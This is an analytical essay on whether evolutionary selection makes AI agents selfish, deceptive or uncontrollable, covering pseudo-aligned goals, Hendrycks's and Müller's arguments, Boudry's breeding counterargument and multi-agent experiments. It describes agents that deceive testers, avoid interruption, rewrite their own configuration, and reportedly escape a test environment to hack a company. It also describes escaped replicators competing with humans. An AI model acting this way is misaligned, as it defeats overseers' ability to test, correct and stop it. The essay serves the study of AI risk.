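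A more modest version of the argument is plausible. If reviewers can examine 100 artifacts a day and the system produces 1,000, the developer has to slow it down, leave most artifacts unchecked, or keep them so similar that one review covers ten. The developer faces this choice until reviewers can keep up. Sheth and colleagues' evidence is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry, but nobody can say how many were due to the registry's fast growth, because there is no slower-growing registry to compare it with.

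### Goals that selection cannot tell apart

Even a developer who could predict everything an agent did during evolution might not know what the agent was pursuing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) examines this problem in learned models, such as neural networks, that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search for actions that score well on some objective. The paper calls this mesa-optimization and the process that produced the model the base optimizer. When evolution is the base optimizer, its objective is the explicit incentive and the model's own objective is the agent incentive. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the two objectives to match.

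The argument starts from the premise that selection acts on behaviour. An environment lets an agent reproduce because of what the agent does, whatever its reasons. If $\pi$ is an agent's way of choosing actions, $D$ the range of situations it meets, and $w$ the number of descendants an action brings in a situation $s$, then its fitness is

$$W(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,[\,w(s,\pi(s))\,]$$

Two agents that act alike in every situation in $D$ have the same fitness, even if they have different goals. Selection can't separate them.

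The next premise is that many goals lead to the same behaviour in the environment where selection takes place. Suppose robots evolve in a building where every charging point has a lamp above it and there are no other lamps. Robots that seek light and robots that seek electricity will both reach the chargers and leave equally many descendants. But if detecting light takes simpler circuits, and this lets the light-seekers leave 2 per cent more descendants in each generation, selection will favour seeking light, which is only a proxy for seeking electricity. Light-seekers that start as one robot in a thousand will become the majority after 349 generations.

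Finally, conditions have to change, for example to a building where some lamps have no charger beneath them. There, the light-seeker parks under a lamp until its battery runs out. Hubinger and colleagues call a model pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective during training but not more widely. Agents can therefore pass every test during evolution and still pursue something else in a new situation.

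A robot that runs out of power under a lamp is a nuisance, and the argument's main weakness is that it gives no reason by itself to expect anything worse. To be dangerous, an agent has to stay competent in the new conditions while it pursues the wrong goal, for instance by preventing people from switching off the lights. It must also have a goal, and Hubinger and colleagues stress that not every machine-learning system contains an optimizer. A POET walker might contain only useful links between joint angles and leg movements, in which case it would fall over on unfamiliar ground.

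Because open-ended worlds keep changing, they may also remove many fragile proxies. Suppose one robot in twenty starts in a building where seeking light leaves it with no descendants. Light-seekers then average about 0.97 descendants for each one left by electricity-seekers, so their 2 per cent saving no longer makes up for the loss. A designer can produce the same effect by deliberately varying the world.

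Varied environments are only a partial solution. They can narrow the gap between the explicit incentive and the agent incentive, but not the gap between the explicit incentive and what the designer hoped for. An agent whose goals serve its fitness in every world it meets is in effect pursuing its own reproduction, which few designers would want.

### Selection for whatever spreads

On the last of the three arguments, selection is dangerous even when it works as expected. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people can predict some traits of future AI without knowing how anyone will build it, just as astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

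1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise hold it back.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, with no motivation to cooperate with humans.

The first premise can hold without a simulated world. Hendrycks thinks economic competition will select among agents. He expects companies to give their agents different goals and limits, which supplies variation. They will copy the designs that work for their rivals, so successful traits persist, and some designs will spread while others die out. Managers will check what their agents do at first, then drop the checks to save money after months without an error. Later they will let agents control bank accounts, hire staff and manage other agents. Firms that refuse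 to loosen control in this way will lose to their competitors.

His main example of a selfish trait is being bound by a weaker rule. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told not to get caught. Suppose two sales agents each earn 100 a day lawfully, and every tenth day each could break a rule to earn an extra 50, with a 10 per cent risk of a 200 fine. The expected fine is 20, so an agent that always breaks the rule earns on average 30 more every ten days, or 3 per cent. If firms copy agents in proportion to their earnings, rule-breaking agents grow from one in a thousand to a majority in 234 rounds of copying.

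A fine of 600 makes breaking the rule unprofitable, so the calculating agent obeys the law and earns exactly as much as the principled one. Even with tougher penalties, the principled agent earns more only if customers can tell the two apart and prefer to deal with the principled one, as with traders who can recognise a cheat beforehand. Hendrycks also points out that a few conscientious developers cannot solve the problem alone, because other developers will build less altruistic agents and these will win.

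*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, which is different from having selfish motives. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder to interpret. Such an AI needn't want anything for itself. The argument can therefore show that humans lose influence without showing that AIs will have selfish motives. Hendrycks's conclusion about motivation needs more support than selection alone gives it.

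Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reach a similar conclusion from biology in *Evolvable AI* (2026). By evolvable AI they mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may emerge soon, citing work on evolving prompts and models, on agents that reward or deploy themselves, and on AI that writes code for software and robots. They introduce the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings, and argue that in ecosystem settings selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. The parasites that evolved in Tierra are an example.

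*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds the argument that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps an agent escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Breeding for intelligence makes this worse because the abilities developers select for would also help an AI deceive them. Farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk and meat, which did not help the animals escape.

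### How AI evolution could outpace biology

Hendrycks observes that evolution depends on how many generations pass, not on absolute time. A human generation takes decades, but he thinks several AI generations could pass in minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as a generation. Eighty years would allow about 42 million generations at one a minute, but only 160 if each generation is a large model that takes six months to train. The fast rates suit small changes, such as edits to a prompt or a configuration file. Many generations are also not enough. At 20,000 generations a day, Avida would run through about 580 million in 80 years, but its environment would still reward only a handful of logic operations.

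Müller and colleagues give two better reasons to expect AI systems to evolve quickly. One is that an AI system can copy what it has learned directly into its successor. Animals don't inherit their parents' learned skills this way, and learning affects their heredity only slowly, through the Baldwin effect. If a learned skill helps animals reproduce, genes that make it easier to learn will spread, and the skill may gradually become instinct. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and *Instrumental succession* draws a similar comparison with the training of language models, which build the word patterns that people use often into their structure.

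Their other reason is that variation does not have to be random, so selection does not have to wait for a rare good mutation as it does in Avida. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the alternative Müller and colleagues have in mind, in which a language model predicts what abilities it needs to replicate and survive, then finds code that provides them. The nearest biological parallel is bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria that have already evolved them.

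Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This is an early hint of agents making lasting changes to themselves, but it was not evolution, because no population of copies competed.

### Danger before human-level intelligence

Müller and colleagues think an evolving system could become dangerous well before it matches people at every cognitive task, which is the point much of the debate about AI risk focuses on. Their example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. They add that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Boudry, a philosopher who rejects much of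 their case, agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence.

The rabies example supports part of this claim, since it shows that a replicator can manipulate and kill creatures far more intelligent than itself. But rabies has never come close to replacing mammals, whereas Müller and colleagues warn of a new major transition in evolution, a change in the units that evolve, after which AI might dominate or replace humans. Weeds and rats also compete with people for resources, and people mostly keep them in check. To replace humans rather than remain a costly pest, an AI replicator would have to keep growing while people tried to stop it, and its intelligence would then matter again.

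### Who decides what reproduces

The weakest step in this argument is the expectation that selection will escape human control, though the danger doesn't depend entirely on that. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite Hendrycks to argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by how it behaves, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. But the selfish replication they warn of arises in the ecosystem setting, where human control erodes. AI systems spread today mostly because people pay for, install and run them, which gives an advantage to agents that serve their users well. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that reproduction will stay under human control, at least at first, because people decide which systems get computing resources. In that model, people set each program's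 fitness, while the programs design their own successors.

Even this division leaves people with less control than it seems to. In the standard equation for selection with mutation, $x_i$ is the share of programs of type $i$, $f_i$ is their fitness, and $K_{ij}$ is the chance that a program of type $i$ produces a successor of type $j$. The share of type $j$ in the next generation is

$$x'_j=\frac{\sum_i x_i f_i K_{ij}}{\sum_i x_i f_i}$$

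A bias in how programs design their successors can produce much of what Hendrycks attributes to competition. Suppose people can read every program at first, but a readable program designs an unreadable successor one time in ten, and unreadable programs design only unreadable ones. If people give every program the same computing resources, unreadable programs become the majority after seven generations, even though they have no fitness advantage. If people give unreadable programs 20 per cent less, they still level off at half the population. Even if people give them nothing, one program in ten will be unreadable in every generation, because readable programs keep producing them.

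These numbers depend on people sorting the programs correctly and controlling every copy. Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close AI is to escaping that control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings but object that nobody has defined measurable thresholds for it, so regulators cannot tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Müller and colleagues grant that the self-copying that researchers have seen in current AI systems is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to the ecosystem setting.

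## The case that human-controlled breeding keeps evolved agents manageable

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think that people's control over which AI systems get copied weakens Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI selfish. They accept that competition among AI systems meets the minimal conditions for evolution but deny that selfishness follows. In their view, developers who choose which systems continue are more like animal breeders than like nature.

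### What breeders do to selection

Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution, which are variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Both AI products on a market and dogs in a kennel can meet these conditions. If breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating, all three conditions hold and the population becomes gentler.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" between his premise and his conclusion. His premise that AI will undergo selection needs only Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding. His conclusion that selection favours selfishness fits only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria. Hendrycks sets the difference aside on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference doesn't affect whether a population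 evolves, but greatly affects which traits it evolves.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI is almost completely domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small changes and outcompeting other language models. Developers who use evolutionary algorithms still decide when to start, change or stop a run. They will also try to weed out systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking, which should leave those systems fewer successors.

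Domestication in this sense does not guarantee safety. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so nobody should expect selfishness by default.

### Darwinian spaces

Evolution can also be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith developed this idea in 2009 with what he called Darwinian spaces. Each dimension measures one feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves, or how far their success depends on their own traits rather than on luck. Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning the degree to which small changes in design cause only small changes in fitness.

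Populations that score high on these dimensions are paradigm cases of natural selection. Marginal cases lack one or more of the features. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves without mutating, and empires grow at different rates without having clear offspring. Boudry and Friederich place AI development well away from the paradigm cases:

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
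|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Largely engineers who can partly predict the effects of a change |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents, so that lineages branch like a tree | From many sources, as companies borrow from one another |
| Selection | Blind | By people with purposes |

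Only the last row gives much support to Boudry and Friederich's conclusion. Variation by design makes evolution faster, and a designer can introduce a dangerous trait as easily as a harmless one. Borrowing across lineages offers no protection either, since it helps bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Boudry and Friederich also consider the guidance of selection the most important difference.

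They extend the argument to AI systems that escape their breeders and improve themselves. A superintelligent system would probably plan its own successors rather than leave them to chance, so its evolution would still not be blind. But a selector with foresight can apply the wrong criterion. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution with a third kind, in which the system influences the speed of its own improvement, and warns that more powerful systems may sooner reach the behaviour that mistaken criteria favour, without correcting the mistakes.

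### Competition between breeders

Hendrycks could answer that competition forces companies to choose whatever works. Boudry and Friederich point to two risky technologies that became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete partly on safety, since passengers avoid carriers that crash. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

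These cases show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but they depend a lot on special conditions. An airline's customers are on board when a plane crashes, and everyone can see which airline was responsible. If an AI agent makes money for its owner by harming strangers, the owner has much less reason to stop using it. Boudry and Friederich add that AI has so many uses that regulators can't list its ways of failing as they can for a reactor, and that even its makers don't understand how it works inside.

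Proponents argue that breeders directed selection for millennia without understanding heredity. But in their own example, potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants because a dormant gene had become active again. These plants were dangerous to eat even though they weren't selfish and nobody had selected for poison.

### Ngo's proposals for breeding obedience

Breeding for docility is harder in a simulated world, where much of the selection pressure on agents comes from other agents. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo expected the most interesting abilities in such a world to come from agents competing and cooperating, with the official reward serving mainly to prompt these interactions. For example, agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might learn to build coalitions, which their designers would care about far more than the food.

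It is unclear what good behaviour would even mean in such a world, because its tasks need not resemble anything people want done. Ngo therefore proposed using the world to shape motivation, above all the motivation to obey humans. He would change several features of it:

- Humans, or characters representing them, would give the agents instructions, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying.
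- The instructions would often go against what the agents already wanted. Some might even call for things that people would dislike in real life. An agent could then earn its rewards only by following instructions, and not by pursuing some other goal that happened to fit.
- The instructions would come clearly and directly from humans. Ngo thinks evolution failed to make people care about spreading their genes partly because the idea was too abstract to learn easily.
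- Agents would have different strengths. A powerful agent that sees little of its surroundings has a reason to obey a weaker one that sees more, provided they share a goal.

He also suggested moving agents to simpler and safer training once competition had made them intelligent. If the intelligence belonged to a group of agents, its operators could limit it by shrinking the group or restricting communication within it.

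Ngo wanted to teach obedience early because he doubted that later training would remove an established motive. Suppose an agent learns over a long time that amassing resources always helps, and its developers then briefly train it to run a company honestly. It could give up the old goal, or it could work out that the best way to amass resources is to appear obedient until it has more power. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it requires only one new inference, while the first requires the agent to lose a goal that training has reinforced many times.

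Critics pointed out that the same thing could happen with obedience training, since an agent might obey only in order to survive. Ngo hoped that instructions would work better if they started perhaps a fifth of the way through training and repeatedly opposed the agent's other motives. That should help with a motive such as hoarding food, because a designer can order the agent to give its food away. It helps less with survival, because if disobedient agents leave no copies, an agent that wants to survive has a reason to obey every order. The designer then can't use orders to distinguish it from an agent that wants to obey.

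Another objection is that agents could fake commands. If a population obeys a voice from above, any agent can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that distrust every command not in exactly the usual form. Agents could also learn to obey the characters in the simulation but not real people. Ngo accepted that obedience might not carry over, and proposed varied training, thorough testing and some direct contact with humans.

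### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller and colleagues object to the breeding analogy mainly on the grounds that developers will breed AI for intelligence, which farmers never did with cattle. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds in its summary that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control.

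In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites chess programs, which developers have selected for strength for decades. These programs now far surpass the best human players, yet they are no harder to control. Boudry concludes that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence and has to be programmed in or arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, helps to locate this disagreement. Let $z$ measure how controllable an agent is and $w$ the number of copies it leaves. If copies are on average as controllable as their parents, the population's average controllability changes in each generation by

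$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

The equation applies equally to human-controlled breeding and natural selection. In both, the outcome depends on whether the agents that get copied most tend to be more or less controllable than the rest.

Suppose half the agents in a population always accept interruption, while the others sometimes avoid it and therefore finish 10 per cent more tasks. If a developer copies agents in proportion to the tasks they finish, the share that always accepts interruption falls from 50 per cent to 47.6 per cent in one generation, and below 10 per cent after 24, even though the developer never intended to breed for resistance. The developer can reverse the trend by deducting 20 per cent from the score of every agent that avoids interruption, but only if they can tell which agents do so.

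The chess programs show that the covariance between intelligence and controllability can be zero, so not every kind of intelligence makes a system harder to control. But they are weak evidence about agents that write software, plan and persuade, because skill at chess doesn't help a program avoid being shut down. Müller and colleagues have a plausible reason to expect a negative covariance in more general agents, though neither side has measured it. Breeders have also selected foxes directly for tameness, which suggests that developers could select agents directly for controllability.

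### Are many breeders still breeders?

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that it "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify the model. Users may then select for virality or the ability to evade filters, even if the company selected for docility.

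Boudry replies that most domestication worked this way. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crops through separate decisions, many of them unconscious. He thinks breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction, just as dog breeders produced many different kinds of dogs. When users breed for addictive or offensive AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

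He is right that many selectors don't add up to blind selection, but the diversity of their tastes offers only limited protection. Opposing preferences cancel out across the population, while the effect of a preference that most selectors share builds up, even if the preference is weak. If nearly all users try the agents they hear about most, agents that promote themselves will spread even among users whose other preferences differ. A shared preference can also make agents safer, as when nearly all dog owners want a dog that doesn't bite them.

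Boudry's comparison with tobacco matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't reduce the danger. An agent that a criminal bred to evade security software is domesticated in the technical sense, but that doesn't protect its victims.

The question of who sets the criteria also divides the two sides over the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system of coding agents that modify themselves. Müller and colleagues think it is closer to the ecosystem setting, but Boudry classes it as breeding because people choose its benchmarks. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to make such disputes easier to settle. It would examine both the model and the whole system around it.

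### Deception under breeding

One objection is that an agent that understood how its breeders select agents might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but they think the objection is close to circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For Darwinian selection to produce that selfishness, agents would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their designers ever responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

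The circularity charge applies only to explanations of how selfishness begins. An agent whose goals differ from its breeders' may have a reason to hide them, even if those goals came from ordinary training. Boudry and Friederich set aside dangers that arise this way because they don't involve natural selection.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry later made the stronger claim that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. According to Boudry, a deployed model gains no such benefit, because its propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

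This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he wrote that deception lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that show it. If companies remove the deception they notice, a model's chance of continuing unchanged does depend on how well it deceives.

Retraining could reduce deception but make the remaining deceivers harder to find. For example, a population might start with 90 honest agents, 9 clumsy deceivers and 1 subtle one. In each round, testers catch and remove 80 per cent of clumsy deceivers and 20 per cent of subtle ones. After three rounds, deceivers have fallen from 10 per cent of the population to less than 1 per cent, but on average nearly nine in ten of those left are subtle. If deception also raised an agent's measured performance by 30 per cent, the subtle deceivers would outbreed the honest agents. The breeder's success then depends on how good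 the tests are and how much deception raises measured performance.

A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents had not evolved over many generations, but the incident weakens the reassurance Boudry draws from chess programs, because the agents defeated controls without needing an evolved drive to dominate.

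### Tests that miss rare failures

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability worsens the danger that behavioural tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders have always relied on such tests, and that for millennia they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics.

The answer is historically sound but leaves out how many copies a model can have. Suppose an agent fails badly once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If copies of the agent then perform a million tasks a day, they will fail about ten times a day. If such failures are survivable, the developer can withdraw the agent after the first day, much as a breeder can remove a dog that bites, but it is not acceptable to wait for a failure when a single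 one could be catastrophic.

Rare faults can also spread during breeding. If each round of testing removes 9.5 per cent of the faulty agents, those agents will still make up a growing share of the population if they leave about 11 per cent more copies than the others before the cull. Longer tests raise that threshold, as would any method of inspecting an agent's internal workings, which breeders lacked until modern genetics.

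### Precaution and its price

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible harm. They go further than the principle does. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they consider planning for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion the only acceptable approach.

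Boudry replies that caution can also cause deaths, arguing that excessive fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel and that tens of thousands of people died early from the resulting air pollution. But he mentions that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for special precautions against truly catastrophic and irreversible risks.

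The Rio wording already allows for Boudry's concern, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective means considering its cost. Planning for the worst case regardless of its probability is much harder to defend, since it could justify almost any sacrifice. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents can be justified without such a strict rule, because society would lose little by it. The Hungarian institute's summary calls for centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", which could end the free copying of published models. To justify such control, Müller and colleagues would need some estimate of how likely the danger is.

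### The shared fear of uncontrolled reproduction

Both sides think uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that many generations of blind competition could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They borrow computer scientist Pedro Domingos's example of millions of robots in a walled jungle fighting for control of the factory that builds their offspring. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he expects someone will eventually release them, by accident or on purpose.

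The disagreement is about how near the danger is and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has not. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant people knew before the pandemic how new animal-borne diseases could emerge, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry is more convincing on timing, but Müller and colleagues' point about acting early doesn't depend on AI having evolved in the wild.

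Biology suggests that a history of breeding would make escape harder but not impossible. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that returned to the wild, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there. Many have thrived anyway, sometimes to people's great frustration.

Boudry agrees that escaped AI replicators would probably be very hard to eradicate, since every attempt would favour the ones that survived it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, and an AI system competing with people for electricity and computers might not need people. Boudry acknowledges one case in which a cleverer competitor wiped out its rivals, when early humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He thinks escaped AIs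 would fare worse than those humans did because they would face domesticated AIs working for people. That defence would work only if the domesticated AIs remained controllable while becoming capable enough to win.

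## Evidence on social competence: cooperation, strangers and deception

An experiment on agents that live among other agents can show whether the agents picked up social skills, whether those skills worked with partners they had never met, and whether the agents treated others well when they could have gained by not doing so. The best-known experiment shows only whether the agents picked up social skills.

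### Teamwork in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. At each time step, every hider gains 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. For the first 40 per cent of a game, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents get no points for using boxes or ramps in themselves.

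In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek simulation, the hiders at first ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use a ramp to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

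The hide-and-seek experiment is the clearest case of the autocurriculum that advocates of social training describe, and it produced teamwork. Hiders often fetched a box each when they built a shelter. In the last stage, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Two hiders working at full speed might have locked twice as many boxes as one, but the supply of boxes was limited, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well the hiders divided the work.

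The agents worked with familiar teammates. In the main runs, all the agents used the same neural network, so each hider worked with copies of itself. Agents with separate networks went through the same six stages more slowly, but they had also trained together.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the skills carried over to new tasks, all of them solitary. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did somewhat better than two comparison groups on three of the five tasks, including one that involved locking boxes in a hidden order. But when they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than networks trained from scratch and ended up no better, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Since that skill transferred so badly to a task with the same boxes, it would be rash to assume that their teamwork would transfer to new teammates.

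Hide-and-seek can't show whether agents have goodwill either, because all hiders get the same score. A hider that helps a teammate also helps itself, and no hider can gain by letting another down.

### Strangers in Melting Pot

DeepMind built a set of tests for how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) explain the need for these tests with the example of a self-driving car maker. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or the majority on the road, so the cars have to cope with both.

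In Melting Pot, a group of agents first trains together on a game. The testers then switch learning off and mix some of these agents with unfamiliar ones. In "visitor" tests, the trained agents are in the minority and have to fit in with the locals' habits. In "resident" tests, they are in the majority, and their own habits have to hold up when a few outsiders join. The 2021 version had 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests.

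Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of learning agent for a billion steps per game. Each kind had a selfish version, which maximised its own reward, and a prosocial version, which trained on the average reward of all the players. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse with strangers than the selfish ones.

A stag hunt shows how this can happen. Suppose two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 points each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2 points regardless. Agents that train on a shared reward soon all hunt stag and always score 4. If one of them then joins a group in which three out of four hunters go for hare, it averages 1 point per hunt, half what a hare hunter gets. It had no reason during training to check what its partner was doing. In Melting Pot's version of the game, two of the prosocial methods matched their selfish counterparts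 in training but fell closer to random play among strangers. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to agents having learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them.

Shared reward had the opposite effect in a game called Clean Up. Players earn points by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and cleaning earns no points. Only the prosocial agents, which shared rewards, learned to play significantly better than random. The selfish agents never established cooperation that could be tested with strangers.

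Some agents' dependence on particular partners was less obvious. In one chemistry game, agents trained with one method did well in training and in most tests, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. They had settled into specialised roles and relied on other players to fill the rest.

Agapiou and colleagues hope that a group of agents in training can form a small civil society with its own norms. They reason that if inventing a concept of fairness would resolve a dilemma, agents that can represent fairness have an incentive to invent it. This seems right, but an agent could also use the concept to work out how much unfairness others will tolerate.

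### Whose score counts

Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the agents under test, and it doesn't include how the other agents fare. An agent that exploits strangers can therefore score as well as one that cooperates with them. To address this, Leibo and colleagues also measured how the strangers fared, because they thought it might indicate how such agents would affect people.

On average, the strangers earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents were poor partners because they had not learned the task properly. In Chicken, a game in which two aggressive players both do badly, prosocial visitors raised the strangers' earnings a lot but made them slightly more unequal. Leibo and colleagues think inequality rose because not every stranger could find a prosocial agent to work with or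 exploit.

On the whole, the prosocial agents were worse at looking after themselves but better for those around them. This is the best evidence in these experiments that social competence and a prosocial disposition are separable. The disposition came from a reward that counted other players' gains. Social interaction alone did not produce it, since the selfish agents had just as much interaction. The benefit also reached strangers whose gains had never counted in training, which is mildly encouraging, but this may only mean that the agents couldn't tell strangers from their own group.

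A public contest in 2023 left the question of disposition open. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams entered agents for the final evaluation, which used 51 unseen tests across four games. Eight teams beat the best of DeepMind's earlier agents. Some of the eight used hard-coded rules instead of relying on learning, so a good score with strangers need not come from training among other agents.

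Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, yet they ranked the teams by the returns of each team's own agents. They partly addressed this mismatch by choosing situations in which an agent could reach its goals while benefiting others. An agent might also have reached its goals without benefiting others, and the ranking doesn't distinguish the two cases. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the entrants' earnings with those of the agents around them and cites the comparison as support for using other measures as well. *Beyond the high score* (2025) tries to infer each entry's separate cooperative abilities from its scores and the demands of each test.

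Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that social skills can often be used for harm as well as cooperation, and better measures would not change that. For example, an agent that can make a credible promise to keep the peace can probably also make a credible threat.

### Learning from others

Social life is also supposed to let agents learn from one another, and here the recent evidence is weaker than it first looks in both directions. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* introduced a Minecraft-like world in which four agents gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters, earning 1 point for each of 22 achievements. Its finding that agents learned nothing measurable from an expert rests on a score called cultural transmission:

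$$CT=\frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's number of achievements per game. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the number for a learner that can see the expert throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ for one that loses sight of it after 50 steps, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ for one that never sees it. In the last case the expert is still there and its tools remain available, so the comparison isolates the effect of watching.

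The expert reached 15.84 achievements. The learner that could see the expert reached 14.44, the one that lost sight of the expert 14.68, and the one that never saw the expert 15.44. The transmission score was about −0.056 ± 0.083, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding a training signal meant to encourage social learning changed the score to −0.010.

But the learner without a visible expert was already within half an achievement of the expert. Even if watching had raised both of the other learners exactly to the expert's level, the score would have been only 0.025, well inside the margin of error. The experiment could therefore hardly have detected successful imitation unless the learners outperformed the expert. A harder world or a much better expert would make the test fairer.

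There was also little interaction to observe, because the agents rarely stayed close together. A bonus for staying within view of one another kept them closer but lowered the rest of their score, presumably because following other agents left less time for exploring and gathering.

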